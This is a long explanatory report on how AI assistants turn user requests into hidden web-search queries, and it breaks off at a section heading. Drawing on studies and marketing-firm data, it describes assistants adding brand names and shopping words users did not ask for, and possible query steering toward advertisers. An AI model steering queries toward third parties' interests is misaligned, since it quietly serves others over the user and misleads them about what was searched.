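# Whose interests shape the search queries that AI assistants issue on a user's behalf

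## What happens between a user's request and the assistant's search query?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, is a product built on a large language model that answers requests and can use other software, known as tools, including web search. The model alone has only what it learned from its training text, which ends at a cut-off date. To answer questions about today's prices or this week's news, the assistant therefore sends a few words, called the issued query, to a search engine, gets back a list of pages and writes an answer from them. The assistant writes this query based on the user's request, and most users never see the query.

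When people use a search engine, they choose the search terms and then choose which results to read. An assistant makes both choices for them. Search engines match pages to the words in a query, so "washing machine door seal replacement" finds repair guides, while "best washing machines 2026" finds shops and buying guides. Anyone who can influence the wording can therefore influence which pages the assistant reads, and so what it tells the user.

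An assistant's search queries may be skewed away from what the user needs. Sometimes the skew comes from habits the model acquired in training, which nobody paid for, and sometimes a company or person has paid for it. Other kinds of skew are possible given how the companies involved earn money, but nobody has observed them. Evidence that a query is skewed does not by itself show that money was the cause.

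### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a user types "my washing machine leaks, what should I do?" The user had mentioned owning an eight-year-old front-loader in an earlier conversation, and the assistant stored that fact.

The model first produces either an answer or a call to the search tool. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, its model Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices, news or facts about particular products, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. If a user asks about a leaking washer, the model could use stable knowledge to suggest shutting off the water and checking the hoses, and stop there, or it could also search for the price of a new door seal. Cost can affect this choice. OpenAI's free and cheaper models rely more on training data because searching costs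 more, according to Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, though this is an outside observer's account, not OpenAI's.

When the assistant does search, it rarely passes on the user's sentence as typed. Microsoft says Copilot builds a short Bing query from a few words of the prompt or of an uploaded file, and uses the whole prompt only when it is already very short. Turning a request into one or more issued queries is called query rewriting. Splitting one request into several queries is called fan-out, and each of them is a fan-out query. For the leak, the assistant might issue "front load washing machine leaking causes", "washing machine door seal replacement cost" and "repair or replace 8 year old washing machine". The words "front load" and "8 year old" come from the assistant's memory. The last query is about whether to repair or replace the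 machine, which the user did not ask.

*How AI Search Platforms Expand Queries with Fan-Out* (Stoy, 2025) identifies eight kinds of query variant in Google's patents, including equivalent phrasings, broader versions, narrower versions, likely follow-up questions and translations. Patents show what Google's engineers have thought of, which may differ from what the company runs.

The queries then go, often in parallel, to a search index, which is a stored and ranked collection of web pages. Google and Microsoft have their own. OpenAI sends some of ChatGPT's queries to outside providers, and it is unclear from outside the company which indexes it relies on. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT has historically used Bing, that independent tests suggest it also draws on Google's results, possibly through third-party scrapers, and that OpenAI is building its own index. The results may include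 organic results, whose place nobody paid for, and sponsored results, which appear, or appear higher, because someone paid. The same terms apply to recommendations in an assistant's answer.

The next step is choosing what to read, and somebody's interests can shape this choice as well as the query's wording. The basic version of Anthropic's search tool adds every result to the text the model works from. In later versions, the model can write and run a small program to filter the results first. A developer who builds a product on the tool can also supply a list of permitted or blocked sites, so that even a neutral query returns results from only part of the web.

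An assistant can base further queries on what it reads in earlier results. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks about drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after looking at the results, search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher typed neither "immunotherapy" nor "CHS-114". The example implies that the drug's name came from the first round of results. If so, the wording of a page that ranks well early on, including product names, can end up in later queries. According to Anthropic, finding a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and making a comparison usually takes ten or more.

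Finally, the assistant writes its answer, usually with links to some of the pages it retrieved. Users mostly don't see the queries, but Copilot has a Sources button that shows the exact query it sent to Bing. Google and Anthropic return the queries to developers who use their models through an API, and those developers decide whether to show them to anyone. People who study ChatGPT's queries professionally read them with browser extensions and tracking software.

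### What shapes the query writer

In most assistants, the language model itself writes the search query, and several things influence the wording. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company or developer places before the conversation. Anthropic tells developers they can use it to make Claude search more readily or answer directly more often. These instructions could technically also cover how queries are worded.

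The assistant then draws on the conversation and any stored memory to write the query. OpenAI says ChatGPT may estimate a user's location from their IP address and turn "What are some good restaurants near me?" into "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user has told ChatGPT they are vegan, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict text, and so learns which words belong together and which names go with which products. A model trained on thousands of pages about one manufacturer and three about another is more likely to name the first when it needs an example, even if nobody has paid for it to do so.

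The last influence is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model try a task many times and adjusts the model to favour the attempts that scored well. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) describes the conventional set-up for search, in which the model learns when to search and how to word the query, the search engine stays fixed, and the score usually depends on whether the final answer is right.

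Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, show what this does to the queries. They trained two small open models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions using up to three searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model makes eight attempts at each question. An attempt scores R = 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and R = 0 otherwise. Training then weights everything the model wrote in that attempt by (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

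A = (R − average R of the eight attempts) ÷ (standard deviation of R across the eight attempts)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so A is about +1.6 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. Training makes the words of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. Every query in an attempt gets the same A, regardless of what it found. A query that found the crucial page therefore becomes less likely if the model went on to give a wrong answer, while a pointless repeat becomes more likely if the model answered correctly without needing it. When all eight attempts fail, A is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

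Under this training, the smaller model's accuracy rose from about 22% to 37%, but its queries became more repetitive. The share of runs in which it issued the same query twice rose from 24% to 42%, and to 54% under a closely related method. The larger model's share stayed below 8.5% throughout, so the problem may be smaller in larger models. Wang and colleagues then added a second, smaller reward for searches whose documents made the correct answer more probable, and repetition in the small model fell to between 25% and 30%. Applying this extra reward only to the words of the query left accuracy lower than using no extra reward. It helped when it also covered the reasoning the model writes just before the query, which suggests that much of the choice about what to look for happens in that reasoning.

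Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, measured query quality more directly. They took models trained by four methods and, at each step of a search, gave an untrained model the same search history and asked it for the next query. They then compared how many of the documents needed for the answer each query retrieved. Three of the trained models did worse than the untrained one, including the model trained on final answers alone, which did worse by 4.5 percentage points. The fourth, trained by comparing individual steps across attempts, did better by almost ten points. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 had no supporting evidence in the document collection. The answer-only model still got 1,697 of those right at least once, presumably from memory, so training rewarded its fruitless searches along with its correct answers.

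Developers could score the search queries directly. *QREF* (2026) describes a separate model that rewrites an assistant's queries and earns reward when its versions recover evidence the originals missed. Rewarding only the answer is therefore a choice, and it is defensible if accuracy is the only measure, since the answer-only method had the best average in three of five settings in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

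All of these are small models searching closed collections of text, and the companies behind commercial assistants disclose little about their own rewards. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, is a partial exception. Its reward prioritizes correctness and user preference, according to *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers*, a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Neither criterion tests the query itself. If a query's wording favors well-known brands and the answers still score well, the reward does not penalize that wording, and training may reinforce it. With factual questions, a wrong answer can reveal a bad search. But a question like "Which washing machine should I buy?" has no right answer, so the score has to depend on someone's opinion of the response, and a response based on a slanted query might still score well.

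### Who has a stake in the wording

The user's only interest in the query is that it finds the most useful pages. The assistant company keeps users by issuing good queries, saves money by issuing fewer, and, if it sells advertising, earns more when requests turn towards buying. A search-index supplier earns more when assistants search more. Google, for example, charges developers $14 per 1,000 queries after a free monthly allowance, and counts each query separately even when one prompt produces several. Advertisers benefit when the query's wording signals a purchase their ads can match. Affiliate publishers depend on commissions from purchases made through their links, so they profit when a query brings up their product reviews and "best of" lists. Sellers gain when the query contains their name or fits their products better than their rivals' products.

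Some companies fill several of these roles. Google and Microsoft each run an assistant, a search index and an advertising business. Other companies have to buy what they need, and a company that buys searches wants fewer of them, while its supplier wants to sell more.

### Honest rewriting and query steering

Almost every query an assistant issues differs from what the user typed, so a difference alone does not prove steering. Microsoft, for example, tells administrators that Copilot's query will not be the user's original prompt. Query steering is a systematic change in issued queries that serves someone other than the user and that nobody would make for the user's sake alone. "Systematic" excludes the occasional clumsy query. The last condition excludes changes that help a seller only because they help the user first, as when someone asks for a plumber and the query finds one. The definition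 does not mention payment or intent, so whether anyone paid for a given case of steering is a separate question.

A working test follows from it. Would the assistant make this change if only the user's need counted?

The vegan restaurant query clearly serves the user's interests. The assistant added the diet and the city, which both came from the user, and the list would have been worse without them. Restaurants in San Francisco gain from the change, but no particular restaurant gains at the user's expense.

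The washing machine case is harder to judge. Suppose the assistant adds a fourth query, "best washing machines 2026". A friend who knew about appliances might well look that up, since an eight-year-old machine with a failing drum bearing may not be worth repairing. But the user asked about a leak, which could come from a loose hose, and the query leads to pages whose publishers earn money when readers buy a new machine. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), written for a company that sells brand-visibility services, records a milder form of the problem in a real request. The ChatGPT user was "looking for a new mascara" and so already wanted to buy something. ChatGPT issued one query on how to choose a mascara and another for the best mascaras.

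The single query about the leaking machine doesn't show whose interests the assistant was serving, because a careful adviser and a salesman could both have written it. Testing other requests would help. If the assistant also searches for a replacement when the machine is two years old and still under guarantee, it is less plausible that it was serving the user. If a version of the assistant that carries advertising searches for replacements more often than an otherwise identical version without it, that explanation becomes very hard to defend.

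## What do assistants add to queries that users did not ask for?

A single odd query proves little, but researchers can find patterns by sending an assistant thousands of requests and recording its searches. The pattern they have studied most is brand injection, in which a query includes a brand the user did not name. Assistants also add the current year and words such as "best" and "reviews", and they seem more likely to search when a request is about something to buy.

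### Brand names in the first search

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran the most careful test so far in *The Popular Get More Popular*. They took phrases that people in Italy type into Google, kept those that name no brand, and had a language model turn each one into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. This gave them 80 questions, 20 each on sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar model, both on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They ran every version ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, which produced 19,200 answers. Within each sector, they sorted the brands mentioned often enough to analyze, 1,176 in total, into fifths by how often Italians search for their names on Google.

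The researchers could see GPT-5.5's searches in the order the model made them. The model writes its first query before any web result arrives, so if the user has named no brand and the assistant has no stored memory of the user, a brand in that query can only come from what the model learned in training. A brand in a later query may instead come from a page the model has just read.

In travel, 45% of mentions of the most popular fifth of brands were of a brand GPT had already named in its first search, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth. In insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%. There was no significant difference in sport or in fashion and beauty. With only 20 questions per sector, the estimates are rough, and the 38-point gap in travel could plausibly be from 19 to 63 points. Travel may stand out partly because six of its 20 questions are about cruises, a market with few sellers,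 but the study does not test this.

An earlier study, *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), linked brand injection to the brands a model recommends from memory. Chen and Koudas sent 651 questions about home internet service in the United States to two small models that OpenAI and Google offer to developers, and repeated this 13 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano added a brand the user had not named to 28% of its queries, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 5%. Chen and Koudas also switched search off and asked each model which brands it would recommend for each question. GPT-5.4 nano wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases when the brand was on its list from memory, compared with 11% when it was not.

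Chen and Koudas then repeated the work in a market the models have little information about, software that helps architecture and engineering firms write proposals. GPT added brands to only 3% of its queries there, and instead got the vendors' names from a first round of results. The 28% for home internet therefore probably includes some names that GPT had just found on a web page, so the first-search figures are better evidence of brands added from memory. Chen and Koudas also used questions written for companies that use their monitoring platform, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary users' questions.

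Models also add their own guesses to searches unrelated to shopping. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared when several models searched for answers to hard factual questions. In more than half of the queries, it first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and in later rounds the share passed 60%. The researchers also removed every document that supported the right answer and let six models search the rest. On average, the models solved 6% of the questions within four attempts, compared with 26% when they had no search tool. Models that search mainly to confirm a guess can apparently abandon a correct one when they don't find confirmation.

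### Web search leaves the preference for popular brands in place

Monaco and colleagues found that live web pages did not correct a model's bias towards famous names overall, although they had expected at least some correction. With search off, a brand that people look up ten times as often appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100. With search on, it appeared in 0.89 more. This effect is small for a single brand, but it adds up, and with search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector on the same assistant.

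The brand names in the queries don't explain GPT's sector figures well. GPT's first searches favored popular brands most in travel, yet switching search on slightly weakened the bias there. In insurance, few brands appeared in the first search, but switching search on more than doubled the bias. Something other than the names in the query must be affecting the insurance results, perhaps the pages that rank well for insurance questions. Running the same searches with the brand names removed would be a better comparison, but none of these studies did so.

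Monaco and colleagues found that in 95.5% of the GPT-5.5 brand mentions they checked, the brand appeared on at least one page the search had returned. Chen and Koudas, by contrast, found that for 46% of GPT's mentions of brands the user had not named, no page that GPT cited contained the name. The two studies used different models, and Chen and Koudas counted only cited pages, not everything the search returned. In their tests, GPT consulted 26 pages for an average question and cited three, so a brand can easily be on a page the model retrieved but on none that it cited. Finding a brand on a retrieved page also proves little about where the name came from, since a query that contains "Tesco" will naturally return pages about Tesco.

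To separate the effect of a product's name from that of the evidence on its page, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank, with search turned off. Between runs, one page kept the same text but carried either its real brand and product names or invented ones. Across 24 questions, the page ranked 0.44 places higher out of five under its real names. About 0.30 of that came from the brand and the rest from the product name. Rewriting the page in the styles that marketing consultants recommend, without changing any facts, moved it by about 0.02 places.

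When the researchers in the same experiment put the names of other real brands on the page, the more popular brand did not rank reliably higher than the less popular one, but even the less popular one ranked higher than the invented name. So the models seem to penalize unfamiliar brands, which is a problem for companies that started after the models were trained. The preference for the most popular brands in the larger set of answers must come at least partly from earlier steps, such as which brands the models recall and which pages the search returns.

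A familiar name can also lower a company's ranking. In a similar test by Chen and Koudas, revealing the names of internet providers reduced how often GPT placed the cable company Spectrum in the top three by 33 percentage points, while Google Fiber gained 12. Many of the questions were about fiber service, so the model may have been using facts about the companies that the short descriptions left out. But when the researchers told the model that they had assigned the names at random, the same description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

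Older work suggests the same for well-known products. *Navigating the Shift*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, had GPT-4o rank items such as family cars from short extracts of web pages, then swapped two names throughout the extracts. Rankings of well-known products moved by 2.6 places on average and rankings of niche ones by 4.6. Shuffling the extracts moved the rankings almost as much, so the swap had little effect of its own in either group. On average, 16% of the items in the rankings of well-known products appeared in none of the extracts.

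### Which requests lead to a search

An assistant has to decide to search before it can add anything to a query, and it seems more likely to search when the request is about buying something. Tannenbaum looked at 80 different prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT on law, technology, travel and beauty. ChatGPT searched for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts (78.3%) and 2 of the 55 informational ones (3.6%). Tannenbaum estimates that commercial prompts were about 21 times as likely to lead to a search, with a plausible range from 5 to 85. The sample is small and comes from a marketing company's own files.

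Such a gap could arise simply because shoppers' questions more often depend on current information such as prices. More curiously, ChatGPT wrote a commercial query for both of the informational prompts that did lead to a search. Two cases are far too few to establish a habit, but both resemble searching for new washing machines when someone has asked about a leak.

A much larger set of records suggests that models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT searched in about 6% of exchanges, more often for travel than for health. They then sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models directly. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

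Part of this difference comes from the models' system prompts. When Amani and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions that outsiders had extracted from GPT-5.3-chat, it ran searches for 478 prompts, down from 634. The model's own tendencies mattered more in this test, however.

Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the assistants' queries based on them had fewer than 10 to 15. In such short queries, an added brand name or "best" takes up room that a detail from the user could have filled.

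Some additions clearly come from the user. Two of the buyer descriptions that Monaco and colleagues used say that the buyer wants to spend as little as possible. When either one preceded the question, GPT and the other assistants put a price word into at least one query in 86% to 96% of cases in travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. Without a description the range was 25% to 46%, and many of the questions already asked about prices or offers. A friend searching for a thrifty shopper would add the same words. The descriptions also slightly weakened the pull of popular brands, and the effect was significant for two of the three, probably because the assistant had to match a budget and could no longer just list the best-known names.

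### What the marketing firms count

The largest collections of queries belong to firms that sell companies advice on appearing in AI answers. These firms have a commercial reason to make hidden queries seem decisive, and they mostly study prompts that matter to their clients. Still, they can see millions of queries, a scale no academic team has matched.

In *Patterns we see in ChatGPT query fanouts*, written for the firm Peec AI, Rudzki analyzed 5 million queries from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok, most of them ChatGPT's, collected over three weeks in April 2026. Rudzki found that ChatGPT adds "best" more often than any other word. It appears in 24.3% of the queries that follow advice-style questions such as "Should I use X?" The third most common addition is "reviews".

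ChatGPT turned a request for help choosing a Samsung phone, for example, into a search for the best Samsung phones of 2026. But some searches containing "best" aren't about shopping. In one of Rudzki's examples, ChatGPT turned a question about introducing a marketing team to Jira, a project-management program, into "Jira onboarding best practices". The count includes both kinds of search, so it overstates how often ChatGPT turns a question into a search for something to buy.

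In 18.3% of its chats, Grok, the assistant made by xAI, limited at least one search to a website it chose, most often Reddit. Perplexity, by contrast, mostly just shortens the user's question.

Seer Interactive's *Initial Research*, written the week Google released Gemini 3, covers 501 prompts. Seer, a marketing agency, forced the model to search for every prompt and found a brand name in 26.4% of the queries. Seer does not report how many of those brands the user had already named. In one example, the user asked for the best payroll software for bookkeepers without naming a brand. Gemini issued 16 queries, four of which named payroll companies, and all four included ADP.

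The firm Genezio separated brands the user had named from those ChatGPT added. Its *ChatGPT Decides Who You Compete Against Before It Reads a Single Page* reports an added brand in 11.9% of 220,193 ChatGPT queries. Most of the added brands were competitors of the company Genezio was tracking, and they appeared most often when the user asked for a recommendation. For instance, when a user asked which British supermarkets offer the best value, ChatGPT issued a query naming Tesco, Aldi, Lidl, Sainsbury's, Asda and Morrisons. Genezio attributes every added brand to what the model had learned before searching, which goes too far because ChatGPT often searches again for names it found in its first round of searches.

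Put side by side, the counts differ by a factor of more than 40, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | Model and setting | What the count covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Koudas | GPT-5.4 nano, US home internet | Queries with a brand the user did not name | 28% |
| Chen and Koudas | GPT-5.4 nano, niche business software | Queries with a brand the user did not name | 3% |
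| Chen and Koudas | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, US home internet | Queries with a brand the user did not name | 5% |
| Seer Interactive | Gemini 3, search forced | Queries with any brand, possibly named by the user | 26.4% |
| Genezio | ChatGPT, many industries | Queries with a brand the user did not name | 11.9% |
| Genezio | Perplexity | Queries with an added competitor | 0.6% |

Model versions also account for some of the spread. Seer Interactive counted an average of 6 queries per prompt from Gemini 2.5 and 10.7 from Gemini 3. According to Peec AI's *What is a query fan-out (QFO) in AI search?*, ChatGPT's queries grew from about six words to about twelve between October 2025 and January 2026. Genezio found that the share of answers based on a single search rose overnight from 21% to 43% when paying ChatGPT users moved to GPT-6.2 on 24 November 2026. None of the brand counts in the table covers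 GPT-6.2.

The academic studies are also limited because they reach the models through developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently. Genezio's *Original Research* reports that across 3,645 conversations, no query from the developer version of GPT-5.2 matched a query from the ChatGPT website. But Chen and Koudas found that even two runs of the same model on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries. Because exact wording so rarely repeats, the absence of matches doesn't show that the two versions tend to search differently.

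### From the query to the answer

When an assistant adds a brand name to a query, it usually names that brand in its answer too. Tannenbaum's larger data set covers 34,960 answers to prompts that did not name the client company being monitored. GPT added the company's name to a query in only 187 cases, and it named the company in 83% of those answers, compared with 7.5% of the rest. Gemini added the name in 264 cases and named the company in 98% of those answers, compared with 15% of the rest. These cases are rarer than the added brands counted above because Tannenbaum tracked only one company per prompt.

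Genezio found that 97% of the brands ChatGPT searched for appeared in the final answer. It concluded that ChatGPT recommends the brands it searches for, but an answer can also mention a brand to advise against it. The figure also covers every brand in the queries, presumably including those the user had asked about, which an assistant could hardly leave out of its answer.

Neither set of figures shows that the query caused the mention. A model that associates payroll software with ADP may write "ADP" in both the query and the answer, whatever the search returns. Tannenbaum's statistical model adjusted for how often each assistant had named the company in earlier runs. The odds of a mention were still 3.5 times higher for GPT and 22.5 times higher for Gemini when the query was branded, but this is also a correlation.

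Comparing repeated answers to the same question shows the query's own effect a little more clearly. Monaco and colleagues found that more similar sets of queries led to answers with more similar brands, even when they removed brand names from the queries before comparing them. *Ask Again* (2026) scored the similarity of answer lists from 0 to 1 and found that scores were higher when the assistant had issued the same query, by 0.06 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Perplexity. The wording of the query seems to matter, but much of the list does not depend on it.

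The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a study that did not involve brands. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a known answer and at most a few dozen short documents, and had ten models search them. In one experiment, the first page of results always held the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. The researchers changed only the order of the two documents that supported an answer.

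Putting the wrong document first raised the share of trials in which a model adopted the wrong answer by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. The problem seems to come from having to decide what to open and when to stop. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer after opening the document with the right answer, but it often didn't open that document. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in about two thirds of trials even after opening the right document.

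In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 points, largely because its searches now missed the documents that contradicted the suggestion. Three Claude models lost almost no accuracy.

Brand injection differs from this because the model supplies the name itself. Xiao and Yu tested something similar by making the model state its own guess before searching, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. Their experiments also used invented names, very short documents and a limited number of searches. They make it plausible that an early brand name narrows what an assistant finds, but they don't show how much this happens on the open web.

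### Does naming known brands serve the user?

Adding brand names to a query probably helps the user quite often. Someone who asks which British supermarket is cheapest wants to know about Tesco and Aldi, and a query that names them will find price comparisons sooner than a vague one. Monaco and colleagues themselves note that established brands often go with trust, quality control and satisfied customers. Seer Interactive's *The Proof* reports that when Seer's founder asked older versions of ChatGPT for a good marketing agency, they searched for "top" or "best" agencies and found lists that obscure firms had written to promote themselves. GPT-5.5 instead searched for particular firms and experts by name, which made such lists less useful to the firms that wrote them. Seer has an interest in this change, since it was one of the firms that GPT-5.5 named, but the problem it describes is real.

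The assistants' preference for real brands in the invented-brand experiment is harder to defend on these grounds, because the facts on the page were the same for real and invented names. A careful adviser might still hesitate over an unknown insurer, since a policy is only worth something if the company pays. That caution makes less sense for jeans or face cream, yet the assistants also favored real names on average in fashion and beauty. None of the studies measured whether users ended up with a better or cheaper product. Monaco and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing assistants' recommendations with an independent list of products on sale, matched for price and specification.

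Brand injection is therefore systematic and helps known brands, but it doesn't clearly count as query steering, because an assistant serving only the user might do much the same. Genezio also found that when users asked ChatGPT to compare two brands, it searched for only one of them in 25.4% of 21,608 conversations. This is bad research and leaves the user worse off, but it isn't query steering, because it favored neither side by much. The client's brand was left out in 50.4% of these cases and the competitor's in 44.5%.

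GPT adds the brands it would have recommended without searching, and it adds almost none in a market it has little information about. This pattern is consistent with GPT adding brands without anyone paying for them to appear. The data don't show any payment, but the studies did not look for payments, and none compared an assistant that carries advertising with an identical one that doesn't.

Well-known companies benefit without paying the assistant's maker, because the assistant can add their names to a search before it has read anything about their rivals. Advertising may still have helped them indirectly, since a company that has advertised for decades has probably had more written about it, and models learn from that text. Newcomers and small specialists lose out, as do users they would have suited better. The words "best" and "reviews" send readers to publishers of rankings and to review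 sites, and some publishers now write pages to match such queries. Marketing firms also gain, because companies that learn their names are missing from ChatGPT's searches may hire them.

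## Did advertising bias search engines before assistants arrived?

When Google was still a research project at Stanford University, its two founders predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers" (Brin and Page, 1998). The prediction appeared in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, a paper that mostly explained how their prototype worked.

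Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype search engine. The first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which ranked highly because of the web pages that linked to it. They thought a search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

Brin and Page also described how the bias might work. OpenText, an early search engine, reportedly sold companies the top places for particular queries, which caused an uproar. A more cautious search company could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies' pages and lower those of their competitors, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that query, which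 a better search engine would have made unnecessary. Brin and Page did not show that anyone had hidden the page on purpose.

Google began selling ads in 2000, and researchers have since found plenty of evidence that search companies favor whatever earns them money when deciding what goes at the top of the page. In these cases the user's query stays the same, and the search engine changes which pages appear or their order. The evidence that Google changed people's queries to make money is much weaker, although a widely shared article claimed that it did.

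### The claim that Google swapped queries for money

In October 2023, WIRED published an opinion piece by Megan Gray, a former US Federal Trade Commission lawyer and a former executive at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. At the US government's antitrust trial against Google, Gray had seen an internal Google slide about "semantic matching", or matching by meaning as well as by exact words. She concluded that Google altered queries to produce more commercial results, probably billions of times a day. In her example, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2023) quotes, someone searches for "children's clothing" and Google secretly runs a search for "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear" instead.

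Gray thought Google would gain in two ways. The new query would bring up more shopping pages, which would tempt people to buy, and it would trigger ads from stores such as TJ Maxx, which pay Google for each click. Belshaw reproduces that passage in *Perhaps switch to another search engine?* If Gray had been right, this would have been query steering on an enormous scale, with Google adding brand names to people's searches to make money.

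Google denied it within days. Danny Sullivan, Google's spokesman for search, said that the company does not replace queries with ones that earn more money, and that its ad systems do not affect organic results. He said that Gray had misunderstood how Google matches ads to searches, which is a separate process.

The slide supported Google's account. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, got a copy from Google's press office and posted it. Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* reports that the slide was titled "Advertisers benefit via closing recall gaps". Recall here means the share of relevant searches on which an ad gets a chance to appear. A commenter quoted in *Google Changes Search Queries to Show More Ads* (2023), a running record of the dispute, argued that Gray had read the example backwards, and that when a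 user types the brand name, Google lets an advertiser that chose the keyword "children's clothing" compete to show an ad.

Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, also looked for support for the claim in the trial exhibits the Justice Department had posted. *Available Evidence Does Not Support the Claim That Google Silently Alters Search Queries* reports that he found one flowchart of Google Search that included a "query rewriter". Nothing in it suggested that the rewriter did more than interpret what the user meant. But the flowchart came from a presentation whose public version was redacted and shortened, so it could not settle the matter.

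WIRED removed the piece on 6 October, saying it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards. Gray replied that Google had demanded the removal based on a single page, which she had seen in court for only a few seconds. She had asked to see all the pages shown in open court, but Google did not send them. She also said WIRED deleted her piece without speaking to her. She conceded that semantic matching might be "a red herring" but stood by what she called her central point, that Google's search and ad teams were working together to turn non-commercial queries into commercial ones. Google denied this too.

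A document that came out later gives Gray's broader point some support. In early 2019, Google declared a seven-week internal emergency because growth in searches had slowed, and it reassigned engineers from its search and browser teams to find out why. A presentation from that April refers to a "strong separation between Ads and Search" but also describes the two teams as "working together to recapture this commercial intent". This makes it harder to believe that the search team paid no attention to revenue. But the presentation does not show Google replacing the words people typed, which is different from trying to get them to make more commercial searches.

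Heer thought it plausible that financial interests shaped Google's rankings in some way, but found that Gray's documents did not show it. He also thought her article had made the subject harder to discuss, because Google could deny one specific accusation and leave the vaguer suspicions unanswered.

### Matching ads and fetching pages

The dispute turned on two processes that both begin with the user's query. The first finds organic results. Google corrects spelling and looks for synonyms, so a search for "children's clothing" can find a page that only mentions "kids' clothes". A document published by the US Department of Justice describes one part of this system, called RankEmbed. It converts the query and each page into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares them with a dot product:

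score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q₁ is the first number for the query and d₁ is the first number for the page. Pages close in meaning to the query tend to get high scores, even if they share few words with it. Google can therefore find pages worded very differently from the user's query without replacing the query.

The second process picks the ads. Advertisers choose keywords and decide how closely a search must match them, but Google sets the rules for what counts as a match. When Google loosens those rules, more ads become eligible for the same search, even if the organic results don't change.

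A hypothetical auction shows how this affects prices. Suppose that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and that two shops have chosen the keyword "Nikolai kidswear". One bids $2.00 per click and the other $1.20, so the first wins and pays $1.20. If looser matching also admits a general children's clothing shop that bids $1.80, the first shop still wins but now pays $1.80. Google earns 50% more from the click, and the user sees the same page as before. (Google's real auctions also take the quality of the ads into account.)

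Looser matching can also change which ad wins, and the new ad may suit the user better or worse. The user can still skip it and read the organic results below. If Google had replaced the query used to find those results, the user would have had no unaffected results to read instead.

### What the court found about Google's ads

In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside search results. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies, Google did this through exclusive distribution agreements, which made it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

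The court found that Google could "increase text ads prices without any meaningful competitive restraint". According to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*, Google did this by adjusting its auctions with what it called "pricing knobs". It made these changes mainly to increase revenue, without considering rivals' prices or improving the ads. In closing arguments, the plaintiffs showed a slide with the phrase "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue" (US Department of Justice, *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*). The plaintiffs chose that phrase to make their case, and it concerns the order of ads, not organic results.

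As a remedy, the plaintiffs wanted Google to restore an exact-match keyword option, which would let advertisers limit their ads to searches for the words they had chosen. In September 2025, the court refused to require this but ordered Google to disclose important changes to its ad auctions. Advertisers can still list words that they do not want to trigger their ads, but they have to anticipate every unwanted match.

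These findings show that Google used its control of a hidden system to earn more from advertisers. Users may have paid indirectly if shops raised prices to cover the cost of ads. The court did not find that Google had replaced users' queries to fetch more profitable organic results.

### How Google places its own services

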